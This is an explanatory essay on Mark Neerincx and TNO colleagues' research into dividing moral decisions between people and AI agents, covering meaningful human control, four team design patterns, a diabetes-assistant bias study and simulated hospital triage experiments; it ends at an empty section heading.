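# Mark Neerincx on dividing moral decisions between people and AI agents

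## Why a person should answer for the team's moral decisions

Mark Neerincx studies how people work together with robots and intelligent software. He is professor of human-centred computing at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and principal scientist at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation. His fields include health, security, defence and space, according to TU Delft's short biography, *Prof. Dr. Mark Neerincx*. In 2016 he and two colleagues published design patterns for teams of people, software and robots in high-risk work. In 2020 he and others built on these to propose patterns for moral decisions.

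Those later patterns deal with the narrow problem of who should make a moral decision in a team of people and machines, and who should answer for it afterwards. The answer is not obvious, because machines do not reach decisions as people do. According to Neerincx's staff profile at TNO, the two processes differ fundamentally, and the difference brings risks as well as opportunities.

### The terms, in one example

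Suppose a nurse and a robot look after an elderly man at home. The robot brings his meals and reminds him to take his pills. One morning he refuses the pills and asks the robot not to tell anyone.

The nurse and the robot are a human-agent team, which is one or more people and AI agents (software or robots) working towards a shared goal. Bringing a meal is routine, but whether to report the refusal is a morally sensitive decision, meaning that it affects people's welfare, rights or values enough to need moral judgement. It requires weighing the man's health against his privacy.

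The robot might carry on with the meals and pass this one decision to the nurse. This is dynamic task allocation, which means deciding during the work, case by case, whether a person or an agent makes a decision. How much the robot can contribute depends on whether it is an artificial moral agent, an agent that can deal with moral matters. A partial moral agent could notice the conflict and explain it to the nurse, while a full one could settle it alone. This distinction comes from *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020), which Neerincx co-wrote. The paper presents four team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions, in words and pictures, of how people and agents divide work, with the requirements, advantages and disadvantages of each. The patterns range from a person making every moral decision to an agent making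 them all.

If the man collapses a week later, his family will want to know who is to blame. A responsibility gap occurs when a system does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The usual remedy is meaningful human control, in which a person can understand and influence the system enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and is now also used in discussions of cars and hospitals.

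### The argument

An AI agent has no legal position, so nobody can put it on trial or take away its licence. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) inferred from this that people must be accountable when an agent breaks ethical guidelines, and that they therefore need control over it. Their study, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, came from a TNO group that did not include Neerincx. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) made the same inference about robots that enter burning buildings in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*. Legislatures could give agents a legal position, as they did when they gave companies legal personality. But punishing a robot would achieve little if it had nothing to lose, so the argument would probably still hold after such a change.

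The argument that a person must answer also assumes that somebody must. The 2020 paper takes for granted that it must be possible to hold someone responsible when surgery fails. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that humanitarian law requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for deaths in war. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp 2022) lists philosophers who deny that technology creates responsibility gaps, where nobody can justly be held responsible, and others who question whether such gaps are bad in themselves. Veluwenkamp thinks that even if somebody is always responsible, the right person still needs the kind of control that responsibility requires.

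The next premise is that blaming the nurse for the collapse is fair only if she could have known about the refusal and done something about it. The law partly reflects this. A person can be strictly liable with only simple causal control over events, whereas criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. So the argument is about blame, not compensation, since a manufacturer's insurer can compensate the family without understanding what happened.

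If a person is to answer for the team's moral decisions, designers must therefore ensure that the team gives that person the understanding and control that make this fair. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), a chapter Neerincx co-wrote, says the person needs enough time, enough information and an awareness of the situation.

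This argument is easy to confuse with a prediction about engineering that often accompanies it. In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues also wrote that full artificial moral agents were unlikely in the short term, "if ever". The argument would stand even if that prediction proved wrong, since a machine that decides wisely still cannot answer for what it does. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman connect the two claims more closely in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (2025). On their account, full moral agency would require people to hold the agents themselves accountable, which conflicts with the aim of finding a responsible person. The 2020 definition required only a proper moral decision in any situation, so a robot could meet it and still leave a responsibility gap.

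### Tracking and tracing

This whole line of work relies on an account of what sort of control makes blame fair, which two philosophers at TU Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, gave in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose severe fear of open spaces keeps him from going outside to help a stranger fails the first requirement, because he recognises the reason to help but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person fails the second, because the reasons they respond to are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions on people and machine together.

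The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether it would still do so if things were different, for example if there were children at a military target or the commander's reasons changed. Good results alone are not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but did so by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A care robot that inferred a refusal from a full pillbox would have the same defect, because it would do well on most days but fail if the man hid his pills in a plant pot.

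Tracing, the other condition, requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person among those who design or use it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly blame them for those effects. One person must meet both requirements. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders do not grasp those limits, the weapon is outside meaningful human control even if nobody meant any harm. The idea of tracing extends the ordinary judgement that drunk drivers are responsible for a crash even if they were incapable of control at that moment, because they were capable when they chose to drink.

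A system can meet both conditions and still be bad. Suppose a commander, to gain an advantage, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The commander has meaningful control over the weapon, but the attack is a crime for which the commander is clearly responsible.

### Decisions made beforehand

The argument so far allows the robot to act without the nurse approving each action. She and the old man might have agreed last week that the robot should report it if he refuses his heart medicine, but not if he refuses vitamins. When the robot applies this rule, it carries out a moral decision that people have already made. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a guided torpedo, where people make the moral decision when they launch it from the ship. In the 2021 study, Van der Waa and colleagues also hold that agents may act alone under meaningful human control if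 people instructed them beforehand, the team's behaviour fits human values and ethical guidelines, and people experience that they have control. Calvert (2025) describes meaningful human control as control by people who are not operating the system, in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*.

Early decisions allow more time for thought but rest on poorer knowledge of the situation, so van Diggelen and colleagues recommend settling as much as possible in advance and keeping the means to adjust at the last minute.

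They admit a harder problem, which is that no clear boundary separates a machine that carries out a moral decision from one that makes it. Their definition needs that boundary, because it says that people make all moral decisions and machines make none. After the torpedo, they consider a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound, and then an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Somewhere along this series the machine starts making the decision itself. They also allow that a machine whose moral values all come from people might count as indirectly under human control, but that stretches the definition a long way. A robot that applies the nurse's values to a case she never imagined has a good deal of freedom, and it would be generous to call the result her decision. Tracing offers a better test here, which is whether anyone understood what the robot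 was likely to do with those values and accepted that they would be to blame.

The fairness premise also rules out satisfying the argument by merely naming a person as responsible for the machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that abruptly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver. The driver, who never had control, becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design. The 2020 paper describes the same danger, that of an "ethical scapegoat", in the pattern where a person makes all the moral decisions.

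### Objections

One objection to requiring a person's decision is that a machine might decide better. This objection has force because people sometimes cannot keep up. Van Diggelen and colleagues list three such situations in war: the radio link fails, events move too fast, or there are too many machines to steer. They add that refusing to send a robot may itself be immoral if soldiers then come under fire. In such cases, requiring a human decision could lead to deaths, and its only benefit would be that someone could be blamed.

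One reply is that machines feel no grief, fear or regret, so their morality may be a shallow simulation. This will not persuade an objector who counts only results. Another, which the 2020 paper raises, is that people do not agree on a moral standard to build into machines. That is true, but nurses disagree with one another too. The strongest reply is that even an excellent decision-maker sometimes does harm, and someone must then answer for having put it in charge. But this still allows the machine to decide, provided that a person understood its abilities and limits and accepted responsibility for using it. The argument therefore strongly supports making a person responsible, but supports having a person make each decision much less strongly. To justify the latter, Neerincx and his co-authors must rely on their doubts about what machines can do. In 2024 Verhagen and colleagues wrote that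 they were not convinced that fully autonomous moral agents were feasible or desirable in work with people.

Veluwenkamp raises a different objection, accepting human responsibility but arguing that tracing alone should settle who bears it. The argument depends on two meanings of "reason". Someone who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain has a motivating reason, but if the day stays dry, she had no normative reason, meaning a fact that counted in favour of taking it. Theories of responsibility need the normative kind. An addict, for example, still acts on motives but has lost the ability to respond to the facts that count in favour of stopping. If, as classical utilitarians hold, whatever counts in favour of an act counts equally for everyone, then the passenger, the car's designer and the regulator all have the same reasons for the car to brake for a child. Tracking whose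 reasons the car responds to therefore cannot identify which of them is to blame.

Veluwenkamp sees two other options. Defenders of the account could reject every moral theory of this impartial kind, or they could track motives instead and lose the support of the theories of responsibility they started from. Veluwenkamp finds it most plausible to keep tracking as a demand on the machine and leave responsibility to tracing. Some will object to the premise, because if the nurse promised the old man her silence, she has a reason that nobody else has. Even if Veluwenkamp is right, this weakens the case for human responsibility only a little. Verhagen and colleagues reported the view in 2025 without disputing it, and still require both that people can influence the agent and that its behaviour traces back to human understanding.

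*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) raises a difficulty for both conditions in cases where the reasons do not settle the choice. If neither the man's health nor his privacy outweighs the other, the robot has no verdict to follow. A person is arguably most needed in these cases, because a person can still commit to a choice and answer for it.

The most practical objection is that human oversight may be only nominal. A person who presses a button whenever a light goes on may lack the information to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and then, as Veluwenkamp notes, cannot know when to step in. Machines may also influence the judgement that is meant to check them. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, cites laboratory experiments in which people who worked with an industrial robot became more willing to break a moral rule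 for the greater good, and in which people obeyed robots in authority about as much as they obeyed humans. Most of this research used brief encounters and all-or-nothing dilemmas, so it shows that such influence is possible, but not how strong it is in daily work.

The reply is that this kind of oversight fails the test of fairness, so the argument already rules it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place part of the burden on designers, who owe users a real chance to check whether the system lets them do what they ought to do. If no design can provide this, it follows that the system should not be used. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that some systems may not be morally acceptable to use in any setting. Experiments are needed to find out whether people in a working team actually understand, intervene and feel responsible.

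Legislators have begun to demand more than a human presence. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which includes being able to override or stop them and staying aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The Act exempts purely military systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

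## Four ways to divide a moral decision, 2020–2021

In their 2020 paper, van der Waa and colleagues treat noticing that a moral decision is needed and making that decision as separate tasks, which a team can give to different members. Their four patterns differ mainly in which of these tasks go to a person and which to an agent.

### Tasks and team members

Direct work brings a team closer to its goal. In an operating theatre, it includes cutting tissue, deciding where to cut and making moral decisions about the patient. Indirect work helps the team do direct work well, for example by standing by, supervising a teammate, or handing over a task and explaining its progress and dangers.

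Three kinds of indirect work concern morality. Moral supervision means watching the work for morally sensitive decisions. Explaining the moral context means giving a teammate the facts they need to take part in such a decision. Value elicitation means finding out a person's moral values, for instance by questionnaire, and building them into an agent.

The idea of moral supervision comes from the psychologist Robert Sternberg. In his model, people must recognise a situation, see that it has an ethical side and judge that side important enough to act on, all before they work out what to do. In the master's thesis *Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, Van Stijn (2021) describes an experiment in which people hurrying to give a talk about the Good Samaritan were unlikely to help someone in need. One explanation for such failures is that people often do not see the situation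 as a moral one.

The 2020 paper distinguishes four types of team member: people, ordinary artificial agents, partial moral agents and full moral agents. It assumes that people can both notice and make moral decisions. Ordinary artificial agents, which included most AI systems at the time, can do neither. The paper expects full moral agents to do both at least as well as people.

| Pattern | Who follows the work | Who notices a moral question | Who decides | Agent required |
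|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | Person | Person | Person | Agent without moral abilities |
| Supported moral decision-making | Agent | Person | Person, after the agent explains | Partial moral agent |
| Coactive moral decision-making | Agent | Agent | Person and agent together | Partial moral agent |
| Autonomous moral decision-making | Agent | Agent | Agent, using values drawn from people | Full moral agent |

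In one of the paper's examples, a robot is operating on a patient when a complication arises. Repairing it would protect the patient's health, but could reduce their quality of life so much that the repair would go against a decision they had made beforehand. Van der Waa and colleagues use this example only for supported moral decision-making, but a surgeon and a robot could face the same problem under any of the patterns.

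### Human moral decision maker

Here the surgeon watches the whole operation to follow its progress and to notice moral questions. When the complication appears, the surgeon stops the robot, weighs the repair against the patient's wishes, decides, and lets the robot resume. The robot needs no moral abilities, but it must be able to stop and restart at any time.

The outcome depends on the surgeon's attention. A surgeon with too much to follow may lose track of the operation, and one with too little to do may become distracted or drowsy. If the surgeon misses the complication, the robot repairs it without anyone having considered what the patient wanted.

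In the paper's other scenario, surveillance drones search an area for suspicious people, profile them by appearance and movement, and warn them. Profiling invades people's privacy, but failing to profile may put others in danger, so the operator has to check what each drone is about to do. As the number of drones grows, the operator becomes overloaded, and the team may profile and warn people too often or too rarely.

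Van der Waa and colleagues count it as an advantage that the person is responsible for every moral decision, including the missed ones. But it is hardly fair to blame an operator for losing track of more drones than anyone could follow, and the paper's own warning about scapegoats applies. Operators may even blame themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) presents the hypothesis that after a harmful mistake of unclear origin, people take more responsibility on themselves in a team with AI than in a team of humans. If so, a person's feeling of responsibility is poor evidence that they had control.

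### Supported moral decision-making

To relieve the surgeon, this pattern has them watch only for moral questions instead of following the whole operation. The surgeon therefore knows less about the operation when stepping in, so the robot has to explain the situation. In the paper's example, the surgeon interrupts, intending to repair the complication. The robot restates the patient's decision and explains how each option would affect the patient's quality of life, so that the surgeon can weigh the options instead of repairing the damage on instinct.

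This requires a partial moral agent, because the robot must pick out the morally relevant facts. It also lets the robot influence the surgeon's decision. If the robot overstates the likely loss in quality of life, the surgeon may leave a complication untreated that the patient would have wanted repaired. The paper warns that such unintended bias could create a responsibility gap, since the surgeon made the decision but relied on a misleading account of the situation.

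The relief may also be small, since Van der Waa and colleagues concede that watching for moral questions alone may be as tiring as watching for everything. A surgeon probably could not notice that a repair conflicts with the patient's wishes without following the operation fairly closely. In their example, the surgeon steps in to deal with a medical problem without having noticed the moral conflict, and the robot then points it out. A robot that can do this is already doing much of the moral supervision, so there is little reason to make it wait until someone interrupts.

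### Coactive moral decision-making

Under this pattern, the surgeon is on standby and free to do other work while the robot operates and watches for moral questions itself. When it detects the conflict, it calls the surgeon, reports on the progress of the operation and explains why there is a moral decision to make. The surgeon then takes part by remote control.

The person and the robot make the decision together. The robot might rule out options that violate its model of morality, or suggest what led to good results in similar cases. Van der Waa and colleagues think a partial moral agent is enough for this, because the robot needs a broad sense of morality but not one detailed enough to decide alone.

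The handover takes time, which a bleeding patient may not have. The paper says elsewhere that whether the surgeon or the robot should decide depends on the time available, so the most urgent decisions may fall to the robot even in a team that meant to leave them to the surgeon. The surgeon also cannot intervene unless called, so if the robot fails to detect the conflict, nobody else is watching for it. The 2020 paper does not list this danger among the pattern's disadvantages, but the 2021 study of a diabetes assistant does.

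Of the patterns in which a person still takes part in the decision, this is the one where responsibility is weakest. The surgeon gives the final answer, but the robot decides when to ask, what to report and perhaps which options to offer. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that the person relies on the agent for almost everything except the decision itself, and that this could widen the responsibility gap. A surgeon who could check the patient's recorded wishes independently would be much better able to answer for the result.

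### Autonomous moral decision-making

In the last pattern, the robot makes the decision itself, so there is no handover. Before the operation, researchers elicit people's values, for example by asking them to choose between imagined cases and fitting a model to their choices. The surgeon then switches the robot on. When the complication arises, the robot detects the conflict and decides whether to make the repair.

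In one respect, this makes responsibility clearer than the coactive pattern does, because each decision traces back to a process that people controlled. That holds only if the process captured their values and the robot applies them faithfully. It also matters whose values they are, because surgeons differ among themselves, according to the paper, and in this case the patient's wishes conflict with what a surgeon might do by instinct.

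In 2020 van der Waa and colleagues considered this pattern impossible to implement effectively, and did not expect robots to perform entire medical procedures in the foreseeable future. According to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), a robot at Johns Hopkins University has since completed part of a gallbladder operation on a pig cadaver by itself, though surgeons still controlled every movement of the robots in American operating rooms. The Johns Hopkins robot had learned from videos of surgery to perform a sequence of 17 tasks, including placing clips and cutting (The Robot Report), none of which required it to weigh a patient's wishes.

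Van der Waa and colleagues also feared that human values might be impossible to elicit adequately, and that it would be hard to know when to elicit them again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how stable such values are. They repeatedly asked people which of two imagined patients should receive the only available kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same comparison about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

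This makes elicitation unreliable in the cases where a robot would most need guidance. Repeating it more often would help only if people's values had changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to consider fewer features over time, while others varied more or less at random, perhaps because of tiredness or inattention. A robot should follow a considered change of mind but ignore changes caused by fatigue, and people's choices alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

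Handing over the decision may also change how people feel about it. In a later triage experiment, people reported a lower moral load when the agent decided alone (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*).

### Limits of the method

Designers can nest patterns inside one another and link them together, so the number of possible patterns grows very quickly. Value elicitation, for instance, could follow several patterns, and could serve a partial moral agent as well as a full one. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this. Designers could list all the combinations of a basic set and discard those that theory, technology or testing rules out, although it is unclear how to choose the basic set. Or they could start from a solution to one real problem and generalise it, at the risk of overlooking better solutions.

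The method also assumes that people and agents should form a team. Someone who thinks no robot should operate on a patient cannot express that objection as a pattern. A pattern assigns responsibility within a team but does not settle who is legally responsible. The paper suggests that patterns could help policymakers discuss which arrangements to permit. According to the paper, "human moral decision maker" and "supported moral decision-making" might allow meaningful human control directly, and the other two patterns indirectly. Even indirect control seems doubtful in coactive moral decision-making if the surgeon cannot check what the robot reports.

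### Bias in a diabetes assistant

The 2020 paper used its patterns only to classify arrangements. *Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, a 2021 study by van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues based on van Stijn's thesis, used patterns to design a digital assistant that TNO was planning for people with type 2 diabetes and their doctors. The assistant would predict people's risk of the disease, suggest diagnoses and recommend treatments.

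They chose bias as the moral problem. If the assistant learns from data that include few people from an ethnic group, its predictions may be less accurate for that group, and its members may then receive worse care. Leaving ethnicity out of the data could make the problem worse. Van Stijn notes that type 2 diabetes develops differently in Surinamese and Hindu patients than in patients of European descent, so the assistant needs this information to make accurate predictions.

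Developers can reduce bias by changing the training data, the learning algorithm or the finished model's results. According to the study, this usually lowers average accuracy, so developers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Some methods are hard to accept in medicine, such as one that equalises accuracy between groups by withholding information about randomly chosen people, some of whom then receive a wrong prediction even though a correct one was available.

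Bias of this kind remains a problem. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a test of one model on data from nearly 1.3 million people. The model scored 0.717 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and did about equally well for men and women. But it was barely better than chance for elderly people, who were at the highest risk.

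Making a model fairer may reduce its performance less than the 2021 study assumed. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025), the best method cut average unfairness between groups by 85%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Accuracy is a weak measure here, because the original model was 95% accurate but found only 37% of the positive cases. The new method found slightly more of them. A fairer model may not always perform worse, but someone must still choose which groups to compare and what counts as fair.

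Van Stijn and colleagues adapted two of the earlier patterns to this problem. In the "human moral decision maker" pattern, an AI developer monitors overall accuracy and fairness, and stops the assistant to change its model when the balance seems wrong. In the "coactive moral decision-making" pattern, the assistant measures its accuracy for each group. If the results fall outside limits people have set, it alerts the developer, explains which limit it has crossed, and helps decide what to change.

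How they make that joint decision also has to be designed, so van Stijn and colleagues added a more detailed pattern called the suggesting machine. If diagnoses for one ethnic group are, say, more than 10% less accurate, the assistant simulates every available remedy and recommends the best one. The developer reviews the recommendation and chooses. Setting the 10% limit is then much of the moral decision, because the assistant would never alert the developer to a group whose diagnoses were 9% less accurate.

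The study mainly added a list of what a person needs mentally in each pattern. As the human moral decision maker, the developer needs enough working memory to keep track of both accuracy and fairness, enough attention to recognise a moral question, and enough moral and medical knowledge to answer it. In coactive moral decision-making, the developer still needs the knowledge but must trust the assistant to recognise the question. With the suggesting machine, the list includes only enough trust in its suggestions.

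That is too little for someone who must answer for the decision. The study warns that too much trust may lead to little moral deliberation, so requiring knowledge here too would have been more consistent.

### What researchers thought of the patterns

To find out whether the patterns were usable, van Stijn and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 30 researchers and developers at TNO, and 20 replied. The respondents watched a video about the method and then rated four patterns on a five-point scale: human moral decision maker, coactive moral decision-making, the suggesting machine, and the memorising machine, which reminds the developer what they did in similar cases.

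Most respondents found the patterns coherent and easy to understand, and thought they would apply to other systems. Coactive moral decision-making was the hardest to understand. It scored significantly lower than the memorising and suggesting machines, though not significantly lower than human moral decision maker. Respondents' fields of expertise did not correlate with how well they understood the patterns. The researchers took this as a sign that the patterns work across disciplines, but with 20 respondents they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

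Respondents most often gave a neutral 3 when asked whether each of the four patterns would lead to appropriate moral decision-making. Many said they could not judge this without knowing how a real system would work. Van Stijn and colleagues admit that the question was also vague because it did not define "appropriate".

The written comments were more informative. Some respondents liked the patterns that left the final decision to a person, while others objected that such decisions "should not be in the hands of a single AI developer" and wanted to involve doctors, legislators or the developer's organisation. Some thought it dangerous to give the assistant so much moral responsibility and asked for ways to take back control. Others said that using the patterns would force designers to define what they meant by accurate and fair.

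Several complaints were about what the patterns left out, such as how the assistant would present its data to the developer and when an agent's moral understanding would count as "sufficient". An expert in law and ethics had so many objections that van Stijn replaced the questionnaire with a 90-minute telephone interview. The expert argued that design should start from legal requirements, such as the EU's data protection law, and only then turn to the details the law leaves open, because legal requirements express ethical norms that society has agreed on democratically.

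These results support only the claim that researchers at one institute could understand the patterns and use them to discuss a design. No patients took part in the survey, and nobody used the assistant, which was still at an early stage. Van Stijn had wanted to watch researchers from different fields work with the patterns in groups, but the pandemic and a lack of time prevented it.

The respondents' confidence that the patterns would suit other systems was also only an opinion. Two years later, van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues, including Neerincx, wrote in *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2023) that nobody had yet shown that such patterns could carry over from one setting to another. At a workshop in Amsterdam, they derived three general patterns from designs for firefighting, repair work, wildlife monitoring and emotional care for children. One pattern,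 in which an agent does the work and a person checks it, fitted all four settings. But few firefighters or other practitioners attended, and the group had not tested the patterns in working systems.

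## Tests in simulated hospital triage, 2020–2025

The 2020 patterns led to studies of triage, which means deciding which patients get which care when there is not enough for all. Neerincx took no part in these studies. His TNO colleagues Jasper van der Waa, Karel van den Bosch, Jurriaan van Diggelen and others built a simulated hospital where people could work with an agent under different patterns.

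### The simulated hospital

The participant plays a doctor during a pandemic and sends each arriving patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward, or home. The screen shows the patient's symptoms, fitness, age, profession and family situation. Patients get sicker while they wait, so they can also die if the participant decides too slowly. The researchers arranged the order of arrival so that several patients would need the last bed.

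Van der Waa and colleagues compared three patterns in this hospital. In decision support, the agent shows the doctor statistics, such as a patient's chance of survival with each kind of care, and recommends one, but the doctor makes every decision. In dynamic task allocation, the agent handles the routine cases itself and passes the morally sensitive ones to the doctor, who can change this division at any time. In supervised autonomy, a version of the 2020 autonomous pattern, the agent decides about every patient while the doctor watches. The doctor can ask for explanations but cannot overrule the agent. The doctor influences the agent's decisions through a questionnaire about moral values, which the doctor fills in beforehand and can revise before the next round.

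### A scoring rule for moral values

The agents for dynamic task allocation and supervised autonomy used the same rule. A patient got 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. In the questionnaire, the doctor stated whether they would give priority by age (over or under 60), profession (medical or not), gender, and whether the patient had children. For each preference, patients who fit it gained 0.25 points and all others lost 0.25. An answer of "no priority" changed nothing. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, those with at least 1.5 went to a ward, and the rest went home.

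Suppose the doctor gives priority to people under 60, medical staff, women and parents.

| Patient | Symptoms | Preferences | Total | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 40, a mother | Average, 2 | +0.5 | 2.5 | Intensive care |
| Retired bus driver, 70, a man without children | Severe, 3 | −1 | 2 | Ward |
| Nurse, 40, a mother | Mild, 1 | +1 | 2 | Ward |

The teacher matches three of the four preferences, which is enough to move her from a ward into intensive care. The bus driver is sicker but matches none, so he loses the intensive care bed his symptoms would have given him and ends up level with a nurse who has only mild symptoms. No single preference outweighs a step in severity, but together the four can raise or lower a score by up to a point. The rule also ignores fitness, which the doctor can see on the screen.

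The same rule determines what counts as a moral question. In dynamic task allocation, the agent calls on the doctor when two patients have the same score and only one bed is left. (In supervised autonomy, the first patient gets it.) A doctor who states more preferences will tend to see fewer dilemmas. With no preferences, two severe patients tie at 3 points and the doctor has to choose between them. If the doctor has ticked "prioritize patients with children", a parent scores 3.25 and the other patient 2.75, so the agent gives the parent the bed without alerting the doctor that there was a choice to make.

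### What health professionals thought

In November 2020, seven health professionals tried the simulation in sessions of about two hours. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Thinking aloud as they worked, they triaged 16 patients alone and then a new set under each pattern. A technical fault kept one participant from trying dynamic task allocation. On average, they rated the task's realism at about 76 out of 100.

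Five of the seven ranked decision support first, mainly because it left every decision to them. Six ranked supervised autonomy last. The seventh liked it only if the person could overrule the agent, which would make it a different pattern. Everyone tried supervised autonomy after the other patterns, so tiredness may have affected the rankings, but their complaints were about the pattern itself. One said they did not feel part of a team because they had no role in the decisions.

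Participants had mixed views of dynamic task allocation. Five found it hard to keep an overview, because each patient the agent sent to intensive care left one fewer bed for their own patients. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well, which removed much of the relief this pattern is meant to bring. Two others relied on the agent after noticing that it followed their values. One participant deliberately left patients with the agent so that those patients would get care sooner.

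The professionals felt responsible for their own decisions but not for the agent's, although the researchers had told them they would have to answer for both. Blaming them may still be fair, but van der Waa and colleagues point out that people who do not feel responsible for an agent lack the motivation to control it.

None of the seven participants felt that the questionnaire gave them control, even when they could see that the agent was following their answers. But they had filled it in only once, and both agents used the same answers. Nobody could revise an answer and see the agent behave differently, which is how supervised autonomy is supposed to give people control. The finding therefore counts more against using a single questionnaire than against value elicitation in general.

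The agents could explain their advice and decisions, but the professionals rarely read the explanations. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said. Afterwards they all said the explanations were useful, and some suggested replacing the text with pictures.

The most worrying result was that, in the pattern the professionals liked best, many took a difference between the agent's advice and their own opinion as a sign to change their decision. They assumed that the advice reflected what doctors generally do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact it came from ten people without medical expertise, whom the researchers had asked to assign care to the same patients as if there were no shortage of beds. The professionals made every decision and felt in control, but they were wrong about what they were relying on, which is a serious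 failure by the standard of meaningful human control.

### Biased advice

If people defer to advice in this way, they may also adopt its mistakes. *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a pandemic triage task in which the agent gave some participants sound advice and others biased advice. The results suggest people did not have enough control to correct the bias, but the study was exploratory, so this is weak evidence on its own. The master's thesis behind it, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), notes that the agents gave no explanations. Explanations might have helped, but only if people had read them.

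*Just Following AI Orders* reports a similar effect in another kind of emergency. Participants decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both clinicians and lay people called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

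This suggests changing decision support so that the agent gives information but no recommendation. The health professionals in the TNO study might have welcomed that, since they valued the survival statistics most and five of them missed having them in dynamic task allocation. But statistics can also be biased, and a doctor with a queue of patients has little time to question them.

### An experiment with lay people

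The TNO group ran a larger experiment in February 2021, when many in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds, and published it in 2025. Van den Bosch and colleagues recruited 21 people without medical training. The participants triaged 16 patients alone and then 16 under each pattern, with the patterns in random order. They had three intensive care beds and six ward beds, and followed a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines for such a crisis.

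The researchers had changed the agents' rule, which now combined fitness with the four social factors into a score between −1 and 1 and added this to the points for symptoms. Intensive care required 3 points and a ward bed 2. Preferences could still separate patients with the same medical needs. In the paper's example, the participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. A single 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness scores 1.2 and goes home, while a married 62-year-old nurse with the same symptoms and fitness scores 2.6 and gets a ward bed. In dynamic task allocation, the agent now also handed over patients whose scores were within half a point of each other, so it treated more cases as dilemmas than the 2021 agent did.

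Van den Bosch and colleagues measured control in three ways. For subjective control, they asked participants about their experience and how content they were with some of the decisions. For normative control, they counted the decisions that an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judged to comply with the guidelines. For moral control, they compared the decisions with the values participants had stated beforehand.

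Only 54% of all decisions complied with the guidelines, partly because there were often too few beds to comply. The nurse also judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. A participant could therefore lose a point for sensibly sending a severely ill but fit patient to a ward to keep an intensive care bed free for someone sicker.

Compliance with the guidelines was highest with dynamic task allocation, followed by decision support, and was significantly higher with both than when participants worked alone. Compliance with supervised autonomy was significantly lower than with the other two patterns and no higher than when participants worked alone. More simulated patients also survived with decision support and dynamic task allocation. Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that people who control the team directly make decisions that fit the guidelines better and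 lead to better outcomes.

The experiment supports this only weakly. Each pattern had its own set of patients, and although the researchers made the sets similar, one may have been easier than another. Participants always worked alone first, so practice may explain part of their later improvement. The autonomous agent also had instructions to depart from the guidelines in some cases, so some of its violations may have come from following those instructions. For example, the guidelines favour younger patients, but if a participant favoured older ones, the agent did too.

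Participants liked supervised autonomy least, although it lowered their moral load. Their ratings of control did not differ significantly between the patterns, whereas the health professionals had complained of having no control under supervised autonomy. The difference may arise because the ratings were based on questions about time pressure, overview and whether care was well distributed, but not about whether the participant could influence the agent. Someone who only watches may feel little pressure and be satisfied with the result, so these ratings could stay high even after a person has lost all control over the agent's decisions.

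### Stated values and actual decisions

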